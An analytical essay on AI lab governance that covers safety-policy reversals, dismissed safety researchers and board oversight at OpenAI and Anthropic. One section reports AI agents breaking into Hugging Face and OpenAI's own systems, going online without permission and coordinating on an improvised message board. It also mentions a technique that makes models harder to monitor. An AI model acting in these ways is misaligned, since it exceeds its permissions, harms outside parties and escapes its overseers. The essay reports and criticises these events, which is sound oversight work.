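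In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

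Under the old policy, Karnofsky had expected a very similar finding to force a pause or slowdown. Under the new one, Anthropic had to pursue its Roadmap goals and publish its reasoning. But on November 30, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the model's public release and limits on employees' use of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had also pushed back training. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and Amodei said it might extend the delay in January.

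These events partly support both sides. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold soon after it stopped facing an automatic pause, which supports Karnofsky's claim that the old rule discouraged candor. It then slowed down, though no rule required it to. But Amodei chose the length of the delay and can end it when he likes. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7%. Amodei also wants lawmakers to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before labs use a much more powerful model to build the next one, while Anthropic will try 14 days. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, but six weeks is probably too short to settle the question.

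### Reversals at other labs

The table compares Anthropic's change with reversals at the other main labs.

| Earlier position | Notice of the change | What replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind (2023) | None for the public; staff saw drafts for months | Nonbinding goals, Risk Reports and a promise to delay in two situations |
| OpenAI would release only models whose risks it had reduced to a set level (2023) | OpenAI announced the new clause in April 2025 without using it | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
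| OpenAI banned military uses | None; a news site noticed the deletion in January 2024 | A ban on using its tools to harm people or develop weapons |
| Sam Altman wanted a government agency to license powerful models (2023) | None; he opposed approval before release at a Senate hearing in May 2025 | Support for lighter federal rules, and in 2026 for pacing AI |
| Google would not build AI for weapons (2018) | None; it published new principles in February 2025 | A promise of human oversight and respect for international law |
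| Elon Musk called for a six-month pause (March 2023) | None; he had already incorporated xAI | A plan to make AI safe by making it "maximally curious" |
| Mark Zuckerberg championed open release (2024) | He had said in 2024 that dangerous abilities could change his mind | A decision for each model |

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old exception. OpenAI promised that before adjusting its safeguards, it would confirm that the risks had changed, tell the public, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The last condition may be easy to meet, because a rival's dangerous model would already be available.

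OpenAI called its change on military work a clarification and said the old ban could have blocked harmless projects such as cybersecurity research. By December 2024 it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Altman also changed his opinion on licensing, though he broke no promise by doing so. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

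Musk may not have violated the terms of the letter he signed, which covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker. But a pause at the leading labs would have helped a new company catch up, and he signed without announcing that he had founded one.

Zuckerberg moved toward caution. In 2024 he argued that open models were safer because many people could inspect them. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a model that nobody outside the company could download. He had warned that Meta might do this, so it is hard to accuse him of breaking his word. But Meta may have given up nothing by changing course.

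### Five justifications

Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk have all argued that rivals will go ahead anyway. If one of five equally advanced labs pauses, the public still faces most of the danger from the other four, and the careful lab can no longer study the newest models. But this problem was foreseeable in 2023, when METR asked, in a post Karnofsky quotes, what would happen if cautious labs slowed down while others rushed ahead. METR suggested an exception for this case if the lab told its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic could have made its promise openly conditional from the start.

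Anthropic also argued that the facts had changed. In 2023 governments were setting up AI safety institutes, and a lab could reasonably hope that its voluntary rules would soon become law. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, admitted in an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, objected that people make commitments so that others can rely on them when the environment is unfavorable. Changed facts are a better justification for Altman, who had given an opinion about policy, than for Anthropic, which had told people what it would do.

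The argument that the promise was badly designed is the most persuasive of the five in Anthropic's case, because a strict rule can make safety worse. In the Thursday case, if an unclear test result automatically stopped all work for a year, the testers would face great pressure to call the result clear. But some of the flaw was visible early. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time only in 2025, had already believed that no company could protect its models from the best state hackers if powerful AI came soon. He supported the goal anyway because he expected labs to object to impossible requirements and revise them later. A lab that planned to revise its promise should have made this much clearer to the people it was recruiting.

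Google and OpenAI appealed to national security. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI amid growing geopolitical competition. If democracies' armed forces are going to use AI, it may be better for them to get it from companies that test it carefully. However, Google already knew about both the rivalry and the military demand when it made the pledge in 2018. China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and thousands of Google employees had protested against a Pentagon project that used the company's AI to analyze drone footage.

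Amodei relies most on the argument that a lab needs to be at the frontier to have influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually became more interested in those practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a lab in second place can have some influence too.

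Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. This is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. The argument from influence was also part of the reason for founding Anthropic, so its leaders knew in 2023 that a long pause would make them lose the position they considered essential. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't explain what would convince him. Without a stated test, leaders could use the argument to excuse any concession that keeps their lab in the lead.

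### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to lift its bans on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the evening of February 27, 2026, to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

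President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The contract was worth at most about 1.4% of Anthropic's yearly sales, then running at roughly $14 billion. The label was a much bigger threat because it could have driven away other customers, and Anthropic told the court it might lose billions of dollars. The refusal also brought good publicity, which Amodei could not have counted on, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

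His refusal was conditional. He argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, not that such weapons were always wrong, so better models could weaken his reason for the limit. But he told the Pentagon and the public the same thing, and he held that position under a direct threat.

Anthropic could easily have reused the argument it had just given for dropping the pause, because a rival was ready to go ahead. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits, and Altman later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for the refusal while criticizing its broken promise, and concluded that a stand a lab takes now deserves more confidence than one it promises to take later.

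## How have AI labs treated employees who bring bad news?

Outsiders often learn from an AI lab's employees whether it keeps its safety promises. Speaking up can cost these employees a lot, because much of their pay is stock that they receive over several years and stop receiving if they leave. OpenAI has had the most public disputes with employees who speak up, though journalists have also watched it most closely.

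### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, days after Jan Leike resigned, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or tell anyone about the agreement. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth.

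Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. His signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. But the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't know that it wouldn't.

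Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company and removed the clause from its standard paperwork. That July, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also banned criticism, and said Anthropic would not enforce the ban against anyone who raised safety concerns.

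Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked labs to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors and regulators, and not to punish people who go public when other channels fail. It also covers Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, from around the same time, of how OpenAI had fired him that spring. The official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers. He said OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't also sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

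### The three dismissals of October 2026

A similar dispute began on October 1, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company.

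Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had let in to study the attack. Balesni was trying to get several companies to keep their models monitorable, which mostly means that staff can read a model's written reasoning and see what it is planning. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. The table lists the grounds that have become public for each researcher, along with the researchers' replies.

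| Researcher | Ground for dismissal | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | By his account, OpenAI told him orally that it was because of how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Jasmine Wang | By her account, she had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |
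| Mikita Balesni | None made public | Directors and executives knew about his work with other companies; he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

OpenAI's statements treat the three researchers as a group. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The company called this a "significant breach of trust". In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

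The three also denied leaking information for a September 1 article in The Information about a technique that could make OpenAI's Astra models harder to monitor. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get labs to agree on limits. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

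OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the researchers violated, what information they mishandled or who received it. The researchers had heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI never raised the memo with them. Bot Mutiny found no outside review of either side's account. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, such as protecting the researchers' privacy or keeping other secrets from getting out. Privacy is the weaker reason, since all three have discussed their cases in public.

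The two sides disagree most directly about the rules. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing policies for it "in real time". But the researchers wrote only that they didn't "believe" they had gone beyond their jobs, and that Korbak "made every effort" to comply. Both statements could be true even if they broke a rule by mistake. OpenAI's account also seems incomplete. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune, but Korbak says METR was the reason OpenAI gave him.

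The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI retaliated against the researchers for raising concerns, or that the dismissals were fair. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", so calling for a slower pace can't have been enough to get someone fired. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to managers or the authorities, but it doesn't clearly protect someone who tells an outside evaluator.

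OpenAI had faced a similar dispute that February, when it fired a top safety executive who had opposed plans for AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male coworker, an allegation she called "absolutely false". An employee who raises a concern may also have committed misconduct, so the timing alone is not enough to settle either case.

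### How a justified dismissal can silence others

Suppose a tester at OpenAI thinks there is a 75% chance that the three researchers deserved to lose their jobs. The tester sees no risk in reporting a concern if they did, but a 4% risk of dismissal if they didn't, so the overall risk is 1%. For someone still waiting to receive $2 million in stock, this risk amounts to an expected loss of $20,000 for reporting an odd test result that may mean nothing.

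Vague reasons for a firing make this worse. If OpenAI announced that someone had sent a certain kind of document to a competitor, a tester would know to avoid that and could keep talking to METR. "Mishandled sensitive information" could describe almost any conversation with an outsider, so a cautious tester may stop talking to outsiders altogether. By contrast, when Paul O'Neill fired the head of Alcoa's most profitable unit, everyone knew it was for hiding bad news.

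Wang thought the message to remaining staff was that "you could be next, without being told why". Nobody seems to have measured whether OpenAI's staff became quieter, and the three were describing a workplace they had just left. But OpenAI could reduce the risk without revealing secrets by letting an outside lawyer examine the files and publish a conclusion, and by writing down what staff may tell outside evaluators. The researchers asked for such written rules in their letter.

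### Robinson and Coxon resign

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches. He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then finding and fixing their problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures get bigger as models become more capable.

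Robinson wanted AI labs to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Hiring such people might help, though NASA had many of them, along with four levels of launch review, and still had fatal accidents.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was improving its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had slowed Astra, but Pusateri didn't answer Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a PR firm, which doesn't affect whether he was right.

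Other people left OpenAI over what it would let them publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over research on the risks of AI, and that this had a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish such research. The economist Tom Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that his team was becoming OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", Windows Central reported. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, rejected that criticism in a memo to staff.

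Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on September 7, 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff didn't understand how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff did but were "locked in a race to get there first".

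Two Anthropic team leaders then publicly agreed with some of this. Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that labs keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that the most senior employees worry most. Nolan reported no reply from Anthropic to any of the three.

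Hubinger and Marks wrote under their own names while working at Anthropic, which is better evidence of openness than a list of values. But much of what they wrote matches Dario Amodei's own essays, so it was hardly bad news to him. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was a stronger test of openness because it was about Anthropic's own work. Even so, losing either of them would hurt the company, and a junior tester may feel less free to speak.

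### Why resignations are a biased sample

Counting public resignations is a poor way to compare labs. Suppose 50 people at each of two labs think their employer is reckless. The first lab lets departing employees criticize it, and five of them resign publicly. The second threatens to cancel the stock of anyone who criticizes it, and nobody does. The count makes the second lab look safer. OpenAI's exit agreements could have hidden some discontent in this way before May 2024.

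The number of safety staff matters too. With an estimated two or three, xAI could hardly produce a wave of resignations by safety staff.

Public resignations can also make a lab look worse than it is. Employees who are satisfied with its safety work rarely resign and write an essay about it, and reporters prefer to cover employees who are alarmed. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a journalist admitted to being "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet. An anonymous survey of everyone at a lab, including people who are about to leave, would be more informative.

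### Google, Meta and xAI

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Two months later, Google fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both women worked outside DeepMind, which was then a separate part of Alphabet.

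Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025, claiming that it had retaliated after he warned that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI. He said in February 2025 that the company had threatened to fire him unless he deleted a post that ranked its forthcoming model behind some of OpenAI's at coding.

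None of these employees warned that a lab's own model might cause a catastrophe. But in several cases, at OpenAI as well as these companies, the employer gave a reason unrelated to the warning, and outsiders couldn't check it.

### When the models broke out

Labs also received bad news about their own models in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came after several warnings inside OpenAI. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the company's technical report, which the table combines with later reporting. "Agents" are AI models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves.

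| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Months before the attack | Two employees email top executives that OpenAI isn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
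| July 7–13 | Agents coordinate on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Agents break into OpenAI's own systems and can read 956 stored secrets |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR publishes its own investigation |

OpenAI disclosed the incident within days of the break-in to its own systems, but 24 days after the June alert. In its report, the company admitted that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In the company's defense, security tools raise many false alarms, and nobody can stop a test for every one.

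The executives' answer to the two employees is harder to defend. They said the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no safeguards. This is close to the Thursday case, except that the staff were asking for better monitoring rather than ten more days. The warnings may be part of an older pattern. Five people told Reuters that staff had been taking security concerns to leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

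Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to Yang's (2026) summary of the Times investigation on the Chinese site DoNews. Pusateri replied that OpenAI takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, though Platformer pointed out that no law required it to. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices and wrote 91 pages. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR took no payment. But OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were outside METR's scope,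 according to an Argentine defense university's summary of the report. The investigators therefore studied how the agents behaved, not how managers had handled the warnings. The Times did not reveal the employees' emails until a month later.

OpenAI then paused some model work and began reviewing 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, Bot Mutiny reported. That is a large sum, though it was less than 1% of OpenAI's sales. But on August 28, two days after publishing its report, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan.

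After OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own models, Anthropic, Meta and Google did the same. Anthropic reported four between July 30 and September 9 and investigated them itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had acted recklessly but had not tried to hide what they did. Anthropic also took steps to pause training. Because OpenAI went first, it is hard to tell whether the others would have come forward on their own. According to The Decoder, METR wants all labs to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the labs' own investigations.

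### Letting evaluators in

On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI fired Korbak, its technical contact for METR. The three researchers feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Whether this fulfills Altman's promise depends on how broad each scope is, because an evaluator with a narrow scope can't drop in on a meeting or follow up on a rumor as an employee can.

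Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker publication rights. Under the announced terms, Anthropic gives one organization broad access, while OpenAI gives four organizations access limited to agreed topics.

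METR has already published at least one finding that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In November, it suggested that Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold for automated research. But unlike a bank examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers, METR works under agreements that either lab could decline to renew.

Evaluators also depend on what staff tell them. In the Thursday case, a tester could mention to an evaluator down the hall that the team had run only half of its cyberattack tests. METR's staff could look into it at Anthropic, but at OpenAI they could do so only if test schedules were within their scope. An OpenAI tester who remembered what happened in October might not mention it.

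## Can a chief executive help oversee safety at their own company?

A board of directors learns about a company largely through the chief executive it is supposed to supervise. Most directors have other jobs. They read papers written by managers and hear presentations from people whose careers depend on the chief executive. In the Thursday case, the directors will learn that half the cyberattack tests are unfinished only if the chief executive tells them or someone else is willing to go to them directly.

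Adding directors doesn't solve the problem of managers leaving safety concerns out of the board's papers. Suppose managers pass on 70% of serious concerns. Five directors who read the same papers will miss the same 30% as one director would. If the head of testing also reports to the board separately, and independently passes on half of all serious concerns, the board will miss only 15%.

The most public dispute of this kind was at OpenAI, whose board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications".

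### What Altman told the board about safety

The fullest account of the dispute is Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation of April 2026. They read internal messages and memos and interviewed more than 100 people who had dealt with Altman in business.

In December 2022, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features in GPT-4, OpenAI's next model. Helen Toner, a director who specialized in AI policy, asked for the documents. They showed that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one that let customers adapt the model to their own tasks and one that used it as a personal assistant.

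As Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, left a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it.

The third episode came in 2023, before the release of GPT-4 Turbo. Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model didn't need safety approval, citing the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon. Murati checked with Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative later told the reporters that the matter was "not a big deal".

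None of these lapses caused a security crisis, and the strength of the evidence against Altman varies. The documents Toner obtained contradicted what the board had heard, but they can't show whether Altman lied or confused the details. In India, the mistake was Microsoft's, and Altman is accused of not mentioning it. Kwon's message shows that there was a misunderstanding, but not who caused it.

All three episodes made OpenAI's safety reviews look more complete, or less necessary, than they were. If each of Altman's errors had been equally likely to go either way, there would be a one in eight chance of all three going in this direction. But his critics were collecting evidence against him and had little reason to record errors in the other direction, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems.

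### The memos, the removal and the return

In the fall of 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent three fellow directors about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with his own commentary. Murati had supplied some of the material. He sent it all in disappearing messages so that nobody else would see it. One memo began with a list of Altman's alleged habits, and the first item was "Lying".

Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the reporters' description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" in the memos and in notes that Dario Amodei kept while at OpenAI. Some of the allegations were minor, such as offering two people the same job, and no single piece of evidence in the memos was decisive.

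Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. On legal advice, they gave the public almost no explanation, so the public heard mostly from Altman's allies. An investment firm paused a planned deal that would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars in stock, and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned. Sutskever soon changed sides. He later testified under oath that he did so because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" without Altman, which is different from deciding that the memos were wrong.

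Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Altman attributes such criticism to having avoided conflict too much, particularly when he was starting out. According to people on a call after his removal, he answered the board's accusations by saying, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as an admission that he would keep lying. Altman told the reporters that he didn't remember saying it, and that he might have meant that he tries to unify people.

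### A review without a report

The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation. While negotiating his return, Altman proposed to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the new board consist of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and that "bret handles the investigation". Those three became the new board, and Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. McCauley testified in a deposition that when OpenAI had earlier considered Taylor for the board, she worried that he would defer to Altman.

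The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman would stay as chief executive, and he rejoined the board. The company didn't publish a report, only about 800 words that acknowledged a "breakdown in trust". People involved told Farrow and Marantz that the lawyers had never written a report and had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Six people close to the inquiry thought its design limited transparency, and one employee said the interviewers cared little about Altman's longer record. Taylor called the review "thorough and independent" and saw no need for a formal report. Some of the lawyers also defended the review.

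The review may have been fair, but nobody outside OpenAI can check. Directors who joined later had to rely on an oral summary, if they got one. Altman believed they had all received one, but a person with direct knowledge called that an outright lie. When Uber's board faced a scandal in 2017, it published a 13-page summary of its outside investigation, so OpenAI could have said more without releasing everything.

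### What the Musk trial settled

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024 for fraud and breach of charitable trust. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and several people from the 2023 dispute testified under oath. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not resolve whether Altman had been candid with the board, which was not the main subject of the lawsuit.

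Murati reportedly testified that safety was not the main concern, which weakens the popular story that cautious directors removed a reckless chief executive. But her testimony is compatible with the board's stated reason, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't supervise safety, whatever first made it suspicious.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because lying under oath is a crime. Still, many of the main witnesses to Altman's conduct now run rival AI companies (Musk, Amodei, Sutskever and Murati), while Taylor and Kwon have reasons to defend OpenAI. The strongest evidence is what people wrote before any of them had left. It supports the conclusion that the board received wrong or incomplete information about safety reviews and discovered this only by asking for documents and hearing from staff. It doesn't show that Altman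 intended to deceive anyone.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, within weeks of Jan Leike's resignation, OpenAI (2024) formed a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was helping to check his own company's safety decisions six months after directors had accused him of misinforming them.

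Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The committee's current powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, and they used that leverage to obtain safety commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these commitments. The table shows how the committee changed.

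| Date | Altman's role | What the committee could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | One of the four directors leading it | Make recommendations to the board |
| September 2024 | None | Delay a release, along with the full board |
| October 2025 | None | Require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |

OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair can't be a director of the for-profit company, though he may attend all of the company's board meetings. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, says the attorneys general count everything the committee decides as a safety and security issue.

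The other members are D'Angelo, Seligman, the retired general Paul Nakasone and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He now advises the US government's AI testing center, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He did not intend his appointment as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he urged people to judge the company by behavior they could verify.

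The committee is only partly independent. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone also sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI says in *Our structure* that it wanted nearly the same directors on both boards to avoid fragmented governance. D'Angelo also runs Quora, which sells access to chatbots, including OpenAI's. Altman is still a director of the nonprofit, so he presumably has a vote on who joins the committee that oversees him.

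### Has the committee stopped anything?

In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. At the Musk trial in May 2026, he testified that it had "formally requested a delay" twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the committee does something. But Kolter didn't say which models it had delayed or for how long. The lack of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked for little.

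The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that it has its own staff. The campaign also criticized Taylor's answer at the trial when a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit employed AI safety researchers. He replied that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit makes grants. This is an odd description from the chair of both boards, because the nonprofit's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety, though he may have meant only that the nonprofit doesn't do research.

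The break-in at Hugging Face was harder for the committee to oversee than a launch, because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally. The committee has authority over development as well as release, but it can't intervene in a test that nobody has told it about. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the company's investigation. It is unclear whether the committee knew about earlier staff warnings. In September 2026, U.S. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

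The committee's part in releasing the new Astra model is also unclear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development, strengthened its safeguards and then judged them sufficient for release. It doesn't mention the committee. The committee may have reviewed all of this, but employees and the public can't tell whether it agreed, objected or was only briefed.

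### Who decides on a release?

Altman kept his authority over release decisions after he left the committee. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the commentator Goryachev explains, a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses a model, leadership decides whether to release it, and the committee oversees that decision. Leadership means the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The framework dates from April 2025, so it doesn't mention the stronger power to halt a release that the committee gained that October.

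The other labs also leave the decision with management. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Lab | Who approves a release | Who could overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect |
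| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as one on AGI safety | Alphabet's executives and board |
| Meta | Senior leaders, after an internal risk review | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes |
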